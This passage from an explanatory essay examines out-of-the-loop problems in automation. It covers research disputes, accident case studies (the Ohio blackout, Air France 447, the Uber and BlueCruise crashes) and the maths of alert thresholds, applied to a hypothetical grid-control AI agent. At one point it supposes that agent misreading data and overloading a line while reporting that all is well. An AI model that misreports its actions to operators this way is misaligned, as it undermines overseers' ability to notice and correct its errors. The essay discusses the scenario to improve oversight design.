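Suppose the automation saves the equivalent of one hour's work on a normal shift and adds the equivalent of 200 hours' work when it fails. It is then worth having if it fails less than about once in 200 shifts. Two designers could accept the lumberjack claim and still make opposite choices, because one expects failures to be rare and the other expects a failure to black out a region. Both would need to measure r and f.

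They would also need to know whether the trade-off applies to their own operators. Wickens and colleagues concede that the 18 studies included little evidence from real operators in complex workplaces, because little was available at the time. Most participants in such experiments have learned the task that day. Professionals understand the process that the automation controls, and that knowledge might make up for not having followed what the automation was doing.

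### A test with nuclear crews

In a 2018 position paper, *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning questioned whether the existing data could guide design in complex workplaces at all. In 2020 they published a test with professional crews, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. The test used a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the whole plant and its control room.

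Eight crews of three ran test procedures on a nuclear plant's pressure relief system, with a computerised procedure system to help them through the steps. Each crew worked in four conditions, one manual and three with increasing degrees of automation. In every scenario a valve stayed open when it should have closed, and the crew had to notice and deal with it.

More automation did not make the crews significantly worse at handling the fault. Jamieson and Skraaning's measure of situation awareness improved steadily as the degree of automation rose, the opposite of what the lumberjack claim predicts. But in their own ratings, the crews reported more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because performance had not suffered. They concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

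Wickens and colleagues replied the same year that the experiment was not a proper test. In 2024 Mica Endsley agreed with most of their objections and added several more, in one of 15 commentaries on a later article by Skraaning and Jamieson. The dispute is mainly about what failed, how to measure awareness and what can be concluded from eight crews.

### Did the automation fail?

Wickens and colleagues object that the automation in the experiment never failed. The fault was in a valve, and the procedure system kept working. They argue that in a proper test the procedure system would have to stop working or make a mistake, such as suggesting a wrong step or not reporting a critical state. A system that helps crews manage faults, and keeps working during one, might well improve their performance.

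Endsley agrees with the other objections but rejects this one because she thinks the stuck valve represents many real automation failures well enough. In *Framing Automation and Human Error*, van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024) give a reason to define automation failure broadly. Operators count any loss of the automation's support as an automation failure, even if it comes from a sensor or an actuator, which may not technically be part of the automation.

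Skraaning and Jamieson examine the definition of automation failure in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), the article that drew the commentaries. They argue that a definition can be too narrow or too broad for testing predictions about people, and they use three aviation incidents to challenge narrow definitions.

How relevant the nuclear study is depends on which kind of automation failure a company has in mind. Suppose a grid agent orders a switch to open and the switch sticks. The agent's reasoning was sound, it may report the problem correctly, and the operator can keep using it to look for a remedy. The nuclear study is relevant to this case. Now suppose the agent misreads a measurement and overloads a line while reporting that all is well. The operator has to notice that the agent is wrong and then work without it. The nuclear study offers very little evidence about this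 case, because the crews never had to distrust their procedure system.

At 5:40 the agent has run out of options and called for help, though it hasn't misbehaved and nothing has broken. This most closely resembles the take-over requests in the driving experiments, where the machine reaches its limit and alerts the driver.

### Did the crews know what was going on?

Jamieson and Skraaning measured situation awareness by asking operators, at the end of each scenario, to rate the importance of eight process parameters, such as pressures or valve states. Wickens and colleagues accept that these ratings capture something useful, but think they partly measure general knowledge of the plant. An operator can know that a valve's state is important without knowing whether the valve is open. Wickens and colleagues would have preferred the freeze probes described earlier, in which operators report current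 values during the scenario.

In the grid example, an experienced operator who was asked at 5:40 which facts are important would probably put the state of the fourth route near the top. This answer would score well, even though the operator does not know that the agent has been using the route since two o'clock.

Endsley adds that the questions came at the end of each scenario, when the crew may have already worked out what went wrong, so their answers may not reflect what they understood when the valve stuck. She also complains that nobody had validated the questionnaire. Skraaning and Jamieson reply that no measure of situation awareness has been validated enough for process control, despite serious attempts to develop one, so the same complaint applies to any study in the field.

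That is a fair reply to the complaint about validation. But the lumberjack claim is about whether crews know the parameters' values, and an improvement in knowing which parameters are important is weak evidence of that.

### What eight crews can show

Wickens and colleagues also point out that with only eight crews, the experiment could have missed a real difference in performance. By a standard calculation, comparing two conditions across eight crews gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is about 1.2 times its standard deviation across crews. That is a very large effect for psychology. The result is therefore stronger evidence against a dramatic collapse in performance than against a moderate decline. The small number of crews cannot explain the awareness result in the same way, because there the researchers did find a trend, in a direction the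 lumberjack claim does not predict.

Surprise was probably missing as well. Every scenario included a valve that stayed open, and Endsley argues that after the first one the crews must have expected another. An operator whose agent has worked for a year is much less likely to expect a failure. Endsley also notes that the crews had no competing tasks and were working through a checklist. Earlier studies found that automation caused more problems when people controlled something continuously or had other work to do. The complacency experiments of the 1990s fit this pattern.

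Endsley uses the same point to explain how awareness could have improved. More automation frees attention, which people can use to understand the process until they have another task to do. On this view, the nuclear result is real but limited to crews with time to spare. She also suggests that the procedure system may have displayed what it was doing clearly enough to keep the crews informed. Not all of her objections support the same conclusion. If a clear display and a light workload are enough to remove the trade-off, designers can avoid it.

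The study also did not measure routine performance, so it tested only half of the trade-off. It provides some evidence about f in the formula above, but none about r. Wickens and colleagues treat this as a flaw in the test of their model, but it matters less to a plant manager who mainly fears accidents.

The crews' ratings are harder to interpret. Wickens and colleagues say the ratings deserved more weight because the questions were about the very problem under study. The crews may have sensed a loss that performance data from eight scenarios was too coarse to show. People may also feel less involved when a machine does more, even if they would handle a fault just as well. Experienced crews might even respond to that feeling by watching more carefully.

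### Who has to prove what?

These objections stem from a disagreement about the burden of proof. Skraaning and Jamieson hold that anyone who predicts an effect on human performance has to support the prediction, and that a few contrary findings can cast doubt on it. Endsley answers that, under the lumberjack claim, more automation makes out-of-the-loop failures more likely, not certain, so a study that finds none cannot refute it.

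Endsley is right that one null result cannot refute a claim about probabilities. But to use the claim, designers need to know where the probability rises and by roughly how much. Saying only that an outcome is more likely, depending on the task, the display, the workload and the training, is too vague to help them, so Jamieson and Skraaning have reason to ask for more detail.

The other studies that they cite against the lumberjack claim are small, as Endsley shows. One, on unmanned aircraft, had six participants, and another had three in each condition. In both, performance tended to be worse with more automation, but not significantly. The third had 20 experienced air traffic controllers, who used an aid that predicts conflicts between aircraft. They did better with the aid than without it when it worked, and tended to do worse with it when it was unreliable, though the second difference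 was not significant. Three weak trends in the same direction are a hint that the effect extends beyond students, and they don't show that it is absent.

Endsley also reports that 58 percent of the cases in a published list of 26 automation-related aircraft accidents and incidents involved pilots who were out of the loop or had lost situation awareness. So the problem happens to experienced professionals. But a list of accidents leaves out the flights where the automation failed and the pilots recovered, so it can't show how often pilots recover, or whether they would recover more often with less automation.

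Skraaning and Jamieson note in their response that none of the 15 commentaries defended the usual way of staging failures in experiments. One commentary reviewed 164 studies of automated vehicles and found only two in which the failure arose from several parts of the system interacting badly. This criticism of the evidence behind the lumberjack claim also applies to take-over research, because a driver who gets a clear request, in a session designed to end in one, does not have to discover that anything has failed.

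### Returning to manual control

Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, though with students, for *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (2025). The 204 students first practised for half an hour without automation, then managed simulated air traffic for three half-hour sessions. They had to accept aircraft into a sector, hand them off when they left and prevent conflicts, in which two aircraft come too close together. The sector contained a median of eight aircraft at once.

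Half of the students had a lower degree of automation, which highlighted every pair of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths and left the student to decide which pairs would conflict. The other half had a higher degree of automation, which resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft 1,000 feet higher. Both systems handled the same 24 of 30 conflicts correctly and missed the other six. The students had to spot those six and resolve them by hand, which researchers call a return to manual control.

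Students with the higher degree of automation took 12.1 seconds longer on average to resolve a missed conflict, a moderate effect of a little under half a standard deviation. But they resolved about as many missed conflicts as the other group. They also trusted the automation more and raised fewer false alarms about aircraft that would have passed each other safely. They tended to report a lower workload, but the difference was not significant.

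This supports part of the lumberjack claim. The automation itself failed, as Wickens and colleagues require, and people with more automation recovered more slowly. But Griffiths and colleagues measured neither situation awareness nor routine conflict detection, so they could not test the whole trade-off or show that lost awareness caused the delay. A 12-second delay is longer than the whole time between the request and the obstacle in the driving experiments, but a grid operator with ten minutes to act would still have most of that time left. An operator would also need time to diagnose the problem and choose a remedy, whereas the students only had to click on the two aircraft.

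The researchers also examined whether changes in a person's state could predict a poor take-over. Every three minutes they paused the task and asked people to rate their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement from one to ten. In 2022 the same group had found that two of these changes were linked to response time in people using the higher degree of automation. When someone's trust rose above their own average, they took longer to respond to the next failure, by almost ten seconds per point among the most trusting. A rise in fatigue went with faster responses, but only in people who were not very tired overall.

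Neither result replicated in 2025, although the new group with higher automation was the same size, came from the same student population and used identical automation. Across both groups, people were 1.75 times less likely to resolve a missed conflict for each point their workload rose above their own average, and 1.4 times less likely for each point of extra fatigue. They were 1.36 times more likely to resolve it for each point of extra trust, roughly the reverse of the earlier finding. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that trust may rise as people learn to predict what the automation will do.

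The finding that people recover more slowly with higher automation therefore seems more reliable than the warning signs. The 2022 and 2025 findings would have led to opposite rules for an agent that adjusted its operator's workload based on how much they trusted it.

### From students to control rooms

The laboratory experiments can show that automation slows recovery, because researchers assign the systems, but not how large the effect is for someone with ten years in a control room. Shayne Loft, one of Griffiths's co-authors, has acknowledged that participants in most studies, including his own, see failures at random and can learn only how often they happen. In aviation and defence, he has watched operators learn when they are likely to have to step in. A grid operator may similarly know that the agent performs poorly on stormy evenings. This should make experts better at taking over than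 the students were.

But experts also work under conditions that laboratory experiments don't reproduce. Griffiths's students saw a failure every 15 minutes on average and had practised by hand that same day. A grid operator may go for months without a failure or manual practice. So experiments with students could overstate or understate the effect of automation on experts, and testing more students would not show which.

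Jamieson and Skraaning's experiment tested the right people in the right setting. It gives some reason to think that crews following an automated procedure can still deal with a fault in the plant, at least when they expect one and have nothing else to do. It does not show that they would notice an error in the procedure system itself. Wickens and colleagues say the question is still open for real workplaces and call for more studies of this kind.

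A grid company could run such an experiment in its training simulator. One group of operators would work several ordinary shifts with an agent that only proposes switching actions, and another group would work with an agent that carries them out. Each operator would then face one unannounced failure of the agent, because an operator can be surprised only once. The researchers would ask operators about the current state of the grid during the shift and record how well they did before and after the failure. The experiment would need far more than eight operators in each group to detect a moderate effect.

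## What went wrong in real emergencies?

In real accidents, experienced operators face emergencies they did not expect, which are hard to stage in experiments. Investigators can often reconstruct what the machine did, what people could see and how much time they had, but they have more difficulty establishing what those people believed.

### A control room without alarms

On 14 August 2003, trouble on the power lines of FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio, grew into the largest blackout in North American history, affecting eight US states and Canada. FirstEnergy's operators ran the grid themselves but relied on software to alert them when something changed. The official report, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, traces what happened after that software stopped working.

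| Time | On the grid and in the computers | In the control room |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarm software stalls. | Nobody realises that the alarms have stopped. |
| 14:32 | AEP, a neighbouring utility, phones about a shared line that tripped and reconnected at 14:27. | Operators have no alarm or log entry for it and do not pursue it. |
| 14:54 | The backup server fails, 13 minutes after the main one. Both page the IT staff. | The IT staff do not tell the operators. |
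| 15:05 | A first major line trips. The grid is no longer N-1 secure. | Operators do not know. |
| 15:19 | AEP phones again to confirm the 14:27 trip. | Operators reply that they have had no alarms and see no problem. |
| 15:32 | A second major line trips. | Operators do not know. |
| 15:35 | Power plants and another control centre start phoning about voltage spikes and other disturbances. | Operators suspect trouble, but on someone else's system. |
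| 15:41 | The shared line trips for good. | Operators recognise this at 15:45, when AEP phones. |
| 15:42 | The alarms are still frozen. | One operator tells the IT staff, "we've got something seriously sick". |
| 15:56 | PJM, which coordinates a neighbouring part of the grid, phones about a severe overload on another FirstEnergy line. | Operators cannot confirm it and think AEP has lost equipment. |

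Line loadings would not have given much warning. All three lines tripped below their ratings because they had touched overgrown trees, the first at 44 percent and the other two at 88 and 93 percent.

FirstEnergy's computers were still collecting valid measurements, so an operator who opened the right display could have found the missing lines. But that meant searching many screens by hand, and nobody knew they needed to. The system had no alarm to warn operators that its other alarms had failed. On some of the control room's paper charts, the pens kept drawing the last valid value as a flat line, and there is no sign that anyone noticed. The IT staff restarted the main server at 15:08 and thought they had fixed the problem, but they did not ask the operators whether the alarms were back.

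The operators took the absence of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong. For years that had usually been true, so when someone called to report a problem, the operators believed their screens instead. They had some reason to doubt the alarm software, because it had failed before, though never in this way.

People with working alarms missed the danger too. MISO, which coordinated reliability in FirstEnergy's area, received a signal when the first line tripped. But its system showed only that a breaker had changed position, and staff had to look up which line it belonged to. Around 15:00 its analysis software was also listing several hundred potential violations. Having too many warnings to act on is known as an alarm flood.

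Industry rules gave FirstEnergy 30 minutes after the first trip to make the grid secure again. That time ran out at 15:35, seven minutes before any operator is known to have realised that the computers were failing. The task force modelled what would have happened if operators had cut 500 or 1,000 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 15:41. The cuts might not have saved the third line, which was already hitting a tree, but the model indicates that they would have kept the next important line in service.

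FirstEnergy's chairman, Peter Burg, disagreed. He told Congress that the system was still stable after the line failures and that operators could not have controlled the trouble once it hit, according to AP's *Blackout was beyond control of operators, FirstEnergy says*. He may be right about the last few minutes. FirstEnergy could disconnect few customers by remote control, and its plan for cutting demand relied on sending workers to switch equipment by hand. But the operators had so little time because they had not realized for the previous half hour that the grid was insecure.

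### A warning the pilots never mentioned

Air France 447 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 when ice crystals probably blocked its pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became inconsistent, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to "alternate law", a mode with fewer automatic protections. The captain had left the cockpit, so two copilots had to take over. AIN's *BEA Release Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) gives this sequence from the findings of the BEA, the French air accident investigator.

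The BEA found that the pilots then made "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path". The aircraft stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. Pilots can usually recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but they have to recognise it first. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, the stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the pilots didn't mention the warning, the stall or the shaking that comes with a stall. AeroSafety World (2012) reports that the aircraft went from cruising at 35,000 feet to hitting the Atlantic within four and a half minutes. All 228 people on board died.

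The pilots said nothing about the warning, so nobody can be sure what they made of it. They may have been too busy with the controls to take it in, or they may have heard it and thought it was false, since other instruments had just become unreliable. The pilots Casner and colleagues tested also followed false speed readings, although they knew they were in a simulator.

The autopilot disconnected because the speed readings were inconsistent, and taking over was hard because the pilots then had to fly with those same readings. Similarly, the grid agent in the earlier example calls for help only once the usual remedy is no longer available.

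### Six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The person in the driver's seat was there to watch the road and intervene if the automation failed. She had been operating the car for about 19 minutes, according to the abstract of the *Highway Accident Report* by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

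The car's radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. Fortune (2019) reports that the software first classified her as a vehicle, then changed its classification several times, and never predicted that she would cross the car's path. Its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, according to Smart Cities Dive.

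According to the NTSB, as quoted in Bus & Motorcoach News, video from inside Uber's converted Volvo showed the operator looking away from the road for an extended period, towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Volvo's own automatic emergency braking was off whenever Uber's computer was driving, so the design depended heavily on the operator's attention.

Even if the car had alerted the operator as soon as it detected the emergency, she would have had 1.2 seconds to look up, understand the scene and act. Many of the drivers Schnebelen and colleagues tested crashed even with several seconds to respond. An alert 5.6 seconds before impact would have given her a better chance, but the software had not yet identified a hazard.

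Either an attentive operator or better software might have prevented this crash. Uber told the NTSB that its revised system would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. Uber's estimate suggests that the sensors had collected enough data for the car to stop.

### Hands-free driving in Texas and Pennsylvania

The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) covers two crashes in cars that anyone could buy, unlike the experimental car that Uber's operator was testing. Both drivers were using BlueCruise, a Ford system that steers and controls speed on mapped highways. They could take their hands off the wheel but had to keep watching the road.

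In San Antonio, Texas, on 24 February 2024, a Ford travelling at about 75 miles per hour hit a stationary Honda in the middle lane and killed the Honda's driver. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda was in clear view for about 12 seconds. A camera on the steering column tracked the Ford driver's eyes. The system alerted him with a chime and a message 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash, each time because he had looked away from the road for at least five seconds.

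In the last five seconds he looked back and forth between the road and the centre screen, which showed directions to a charging station. One passage of the NTSB report puts his total time looking at the road at no more than 0.4 seconds, and another puts it at about one second. He got no alert in this period because a glance at the road as short as 0.2 seconds reset the timer. The system rated him as attentive, with medium to high confidence. Neither he nor the car braked, and he told police that he "saw a black thing, and that's about all".

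Ford designed the cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles when the car was traveling above 65 miles per hour, because the sensors can mistake signs and bridges for stopped cars, and braking unnecessarily is also dangerous. The owner's manual warned that the system does not prevent crashes, but it did not mention this limit. The NTSB concluded that the driver understood what BlueCruise could and couldn't do, and blamed the crash on distraction caused by relying on it too much. But he may well have known he had to watch the road without knowing that the car would not slow down for a stopped vehicle.

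Eight days later in Philadelphia, another Ford hit two stopped cars at 72 miles per hour and killed both their drivers. The camera system recorded the Ford's driver as looking ahead for all five seconds before impact, but an image from the same camera shows her holding what looks like a phone in front of her. The system could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in the same direction. This crash is weaker evidence about automation, because the NTSB estimates that the driver's blood alcohol was around twice the legal limit, and she was driving 27 miles per hour over the speed limit.

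### Twenty-four seconds in Spain

The blackout of mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 happened too fast for anyone to take over. It was Europe's first blackout caused by excessive voltage. According to the media briefing for the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid companies, the chain of generator disconnections in Spain began at 12:32:57. Within 24 seconds, the peninsula had lost its alternating-current connections to France and Morocco.

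Grid operators can lower voltage by connecting shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. Spanish operators switched these by hand. Earlier that day, they had disconnected some of the reactors because power had been oscillating across the grid and the voltage had dipped. At 12:32 about 58 percent of the reactor capacity was connected, and there was no time to connect the rest. Automatic systems cut off customers, but this could not stop a blackout caused by high voltage.

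Before the final seconds, operators also had no real-time view of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators were supplying, according to pv magazine. The panel's briefing explains how the equipment failed but does not reconstruct what anyone in the control room saw or believed, so it provides little evidence of whether the operators were out of the loop. It does support Bainbridge's point that a process which fails within seconds needs a reliable automatic response.

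### Attention, information, understanding or time?

In Tempe and San Antonio, the first failure was one of attention, because the drivers were looking at something else. The operators in Ohio were paying attention. They answered the phone and discussed what callers told them, but they lacked the information that the alarms should have given them. When callers supplied some of that information, the operators did not understand that the problem was on their own system.

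The Air France pilots, too, seem to have had trouble understanding what was happening, and bad speed readings made it worse. The operators in Spain ran out of time. But people can also run short of time because they don't know about a problem or aren't looking. FirstEnergy's operators lost more than half an hour because they didn't know that a line was out. The driver in San Antonio had 12 seconds to see the Honda and spent most of them looking away.

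In three of these cases, the people in charge got a warning. The Ohio operators got phone calls, but the calls contradicted their screens, which they trusted more. A louder alarm would probably not have helped them much, because they needed a reason to stop trusting their screens. The Air France pilots had an alarm for exactly what was wrong, but it sounded when they had reason to doubt their instruments. The driver in San Antonio got two alerts to watch the road, but neither indicated that a car was stopped in his lane, because the system had not identified it as a hazard.

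### What accident reports cannot show

Investigators rarely study an emergency that ends well. In San Antonio, another driver came up behind the same stationary Honda before the Ford did. She was controlling her speed by hand and changed lanes in time. The NTSB cites her as evidence that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash, but she is in the report only because the Ford crashed seconds later.

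Other crews had probably dealt with pitot icing, the fault that began the Air France accident. According to AVweb, Europe's aviation safety agency had already analysed cases of it and decided not to make new probes mandatory. Air France had started replacing its probes two days before the crash. Comparing the Air France crew with crews who met the same fault and landed safely would be much more informative than studying any single accident.

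Accident reports alone can't show whether inattention makes accidents more likely, because they leave out the take-overs that succeeded. Suppose operators take over 10,000 times and are inattentive in 1,000 of those cases. If 2 percent of the inattentive take-overs and 0.1 percent of the attentive ones end in an accident, inattentive operators will have 20 accidents and attentive operators will have 9. Investigators would find inattention in 69 percent of the accidents, even though 98 percent of the inattentive operators recovered. They would find the same percentage if inattention made no difference and operators were inattentive in 69 percent of all take-overs.

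Even the accidents are hard to count. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month after it happened, when the NTSB contacted the company. The NTSB thinks the federal data on such crashes is probably incomplete.

Hindsight makes the operators' choices harder to defend, because anyone who knows the outcome also knows which clues mattered. In Ohio, AEP had better information than FirstEnergy but still dismissed its own evidence of a line trip as a "fluke" at 15:20. At 15:45 a tree-trimming crew phoned to report a fault but named the wrong line, and when the operator checked, power was flowing on that line. In Spain, disconnecting reactors looks like a mistake now, but the voltage was low when the operators did it.

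The NTSB tries to allow for this by considering what drivers expect. It cites an experiment in which people watched very brief clips of road scenes, only 1 percent of which contained a hazard. They missed sudden, obvious hazards 57 percent of the time. So the driver in San Antonio could easily have missed the Honda in his last glance, though this does not excuse the seconds he spent looking at the screen.

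The records also have gaps where the operator's state matters most. The Ford's eye-tracking module saved data from only the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, and another module that should have saved images of the road saved nothing. A FirstEnergy operator's log has a 14:14 entry about the loss of alarms, but investigators could not tell whether the operator wrote it then or added it later. If it was written then, the operator already knew at 14:14 that the alarms were lost.

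Finally, an accident has no control group. The NTSB can show that the driver in San Antonio was looking at a navigation screen while BlueCruise steered the car, and he may plausibly have looked for so long because the car was steering itself. But people also look at navigation screens when driving by hand. To find out how much BlueCruise added to the risk, researchers would have to compare how often many drivers looked up and braked on similar roads with and without it.

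## When should an automated system call for the operator?

When Ford's engineers designed the cruise control of the car that crashed in San Antonio, they had to risk either braking for road signs or failing to brake for stopped vehicles. Anyone who designs a machine that calls for an operator faces a similar choice. If the machine sends an alert whenever something looks unusual, the operator will waste much of the day on problems the machine could have handled. But if it waits until failure is certain, some alerts will come too late to help.

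### The alert decision rule

An alert can turn out in four ways, depending on whether the machine sends it and whether the machine would have failed without help.

| | The machine would fail without help | The machine would cope |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | Hit | False alert |
| **No alert** | Miss | Correct silence |

Let p be the probability that the machine will fail without help, and V the value of each outcome. On average, an alert is worth

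p V(hit) + (1 − p) V(false alert)

and silence is worth

p V(miss) + (1 − p) V(correct silence)

The machine should send the alert when the first amount is larger. Collecting the terms in p on one side and the terms in 1 − p on the other gives

p / (1 − p) > [V(correct silence) − V(false alert)] / [V(hit) − V(miss)]

The machine should call for the operator when its odds of failing exceed the loss from a needless alert divided by the gain from the operator's help when the machine needs it. If a needless alert wastes ten minutes, and calling for help when it is needed saves 1,000 minutes of work compared with not calling, the ratio is 0.01. The machine should then call whenever its chance of failing is above about 1 percent.

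Designers can easily estimate the wrong probability. A line at 90 percent of its limit doesn't warrant an alert if the agent can relieve it alone. In the grid example, p rose at two o'clock, when the agent committed its spare route, even though every line was well within its limit. An alert triggered only by line loadings would have come hours later.

The value of a hit also depends on what the operator can do. In the last 24 seconds of the Spanish blackout, nobody had time to act, so a hit was worth no more than a miss, and there was no reason to alert anyone even if failure was certain.

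Lowering the threshold for alerting the operator catches more failures but produces more false alerts. To reduce both missed failures and false alerts at once, engineers need better sensors or a better model of the process.

### Why most alerts can be false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alerts if the danger is rare. Suppose a dangerous event occurs in 0.5 percent of hours, and a detector catches 95 percent of these events but also sends an alert in 5 percent of safe hours. On average, in 10,000 hours, it will catch 47.5 of the 50 dangerous events and send 497.5 false alerts in the 9,950 safe hours. Only 8.7 percent of its 545 alerts will be real.

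Catching every dangerous event would barely help, since it would raise the share of real alerts only to 9.1 percent. For half the alerts to be real, engineers would have to cut the false-alert rate from 5 percent to just under 0.5 percent. That can be hard. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, wrote that cheap, reliable radars were available for cars, but that practical constraints still made perfect detection difficult.

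Given the figures above, the detector is still well worth having, because over the 10,000 hours it saves 47,500 minutes of work and wastes about 5,000. So when misses do a lot of harm, a sensible designer will accept a system whose alerts are mostly false.

But this calculation holds only if the operator takes every alert seriously. An operator who has found nothing wrong after ten alerts in a row may finish another job before looking at the eleventh, or ignore it. If operators act on only half the alerts, the detector saves only half as much. A false alert may therefore do more harm than wasting ten minutes, because it also makes the operator less likely to respond to the next real one. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect.

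Air traffic controllers get a conflict alert when two aircraft seem likely to come too close together. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62 percent of these alerts and 91 percent of low-altitude warnings were nuisances at US facilities handling aircraft en route. They based the estimates on how long alerts lasted and on whether and when controllers responded, so some of the "nuisances" may have been real problems that the controller had already dealt with.

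*The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports on a West African system that did far worse. Experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts from 11 months and classified 313 as false, so a controller who ignored every alert would have been right more than 99 percent of the time.

### Compliance and reliance

Joachim Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004) distinguishes two ways an operator can respond to a warning system. Compliance means acting on an alert, and reliance means carrying on as normal when there is no alert. The operators in Ohio showed reliance when they took their alarm software's silence to mean that the grid was fine.

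In principle, compliance should depend on how often alerts are real, and reliance on how often silence means that nothing is wrong. False alerts should then reduce only compliance, and misses only reliance. With the detector above, an operator has good reason to doubt an alert but almost none to doubt silence, because only about one silent hour in 4,000 is dangerous.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether the two are independent. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range, which happened in half of the 80 half-minute trials. One group had no aid, and another had an aid that alerted them to every failure and gave no false alerts. A third group's aid caught all 40 failures but also gave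 32 false alerts. The last group's aid gave no false alerts but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers told the students in advance which kind of error to expect.

False alerts reduced compliance, as expected. Students whose aid gave false alerts took 1.69 seconds to respond to a real one, compared with 0.41 seconds for students with the perfect aid. Students with no aid took 0.91 seconds on the same trials, so the false-alert group would have responded faster without the aid. They were also less accurate at judging whether the gauge had failed. They still accepted 93 percent of the real alerts, apparently after checking the gauge, and about a third of the false ones.

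Misses had no such effect on compliance. Students whose aid often missed failures responded to its alerts as fast as students with the perfect aid. They knew it might miss something, so they watched the gauge themselves and caught 95 percent of the failures it missed.

Unexpectedly, false alerts also seemed to reduce reliance. Even before any alert had sounded, students in the false-alert group steered worse than those with the perfect aid. They had no reason to watch the gauge then, because their aid never missed a failure. In the earlier *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked the eyes of people flying a simulated drone and found that frequent false alerts similarly drew their eyes to the gauges and away from their other work.

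Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alerts make people distrust the whole system because they are so noticeable and annoying. But the aid prone to false alerts gave an alert in 72 of 80 trials, so students may have looked at the gauge early because they expected an alert within seconds. The researchers also consider this explanation. An operator who hears an alert once a day would have no reason to look early. Each group also had only eight students.

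*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) reports the opposite of this last result. Student pilots did a tracking task similar to flying while a traffic display warned them of possible conflicts. As the researchers made the system more prone to false alerts, the pilots complied less but tracked better, perhaps because they had stopped bothering with the alerts and had more attention for flying. False alerts reduced compliance in both experiments, but their effect on other work seems to vary with the task.

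### Controllers who did not need the alert

In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) looked for the cry-wolf effect in working controllers. They examined radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts at five facilities. For each alert, they worked out whether it was real, whether an aircraft changed course and how long the controller took to respond.

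Forty-seven percent of these alerts were false. But controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no slower to respond to real ones, and no more likely to ignore them. Aircraft at those facilities also did not come too close together more often.

A similar share of the students' alerts were false (44 percent), yet the students took four times as long to respond as they did with a perfect aid. So the share of false alerts cannot explain the difference by itself. A better explanation is that controllers were already following the traffic. They often acted before the alert sounded, and in those cases the alert gave them no new information, so its reliability hardly mattered. Still, five facilities are too few to rule out a modest effect of false alerts on controllers, and differences between the facilities may have hidden one.

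This is only partly reassuring for the grid operator. The controllers coped with false alerts because they were in the loop. An operator who has not been following the grid cannot act before the alert and has to check the readings to see whether it is real. That operator's situation is closer to the students' than to the controllers', despite the operator having much more experience than the students.

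### An early alert or a certain one

Designers can make alerts more reliable by waiting for more evidence, but the operator then has less time. Jones describes this trade-off for collision warnings in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*. Drivers with more time and distance are more likely to avoid a hazard, but an earlier warning is more likely to be unnecessary, because the sensor may be wrong or the hazard may disappear. An alert at the moment when Uber's software recognised the emergency in Tempe would have been correct, but too late to be of much use.

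The decision rule above compares an alert with never sending one. Usually the machine can also wait and send the alert later, so the designer has to compare those two options. Let C be the cost of a false alert, G the gain from a successful intervention and s the operator's chance of success. If waiting will make clear whether the machine needs help, the machine should send the alert now when

p / (1 − p) > C / [G × (s now − s later)]

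Suppose that a storm may reach the grid at 5:40, and that the agent will need help if it does. An operator who first hears about the storm when it hits succeeds 60 percent of the time, and one who is alerted earlier succeeds 90 percent of the time. With the same costs as before, the agent should send an early alert if the chance of the storm is above about 3 percent. At 2:00 the forecast puts the chance at 2 percent, so the agent should wait. By 5:30 the chance is 20 percent, so it should send the alert, even though four out of five such alerts will be false.

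Early notice probably helps an operator more when they are out of the loop, because they have to work out what state the process is in while handling the emergency. An operator who already knows this gains less from an extra ten minutes.

### Graded alerts

A yes-or-no alert sounds the same whether the machine's chance of failing is 2 percent or 90 percent. A graded alert, also called a likelihood alert, indicates how likely the problem is, as a percentage or a level such as "possible" or "probable".

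The detector in the earlier example sent 545 alerts, of which about 48 were real. Suppose its designers split these into two levels, "probable" and "possible." Of the 60 probable alerts, 38 (about 63 percent) are real, and of the 485 possible alerts, 10 are real. The detector is no more accurate, but the operator can now respond to a probable alert immediately and check a possible one at the next convenient moment. The storm could produce a possible alert at 5:30 and a probable one a few minutes later.

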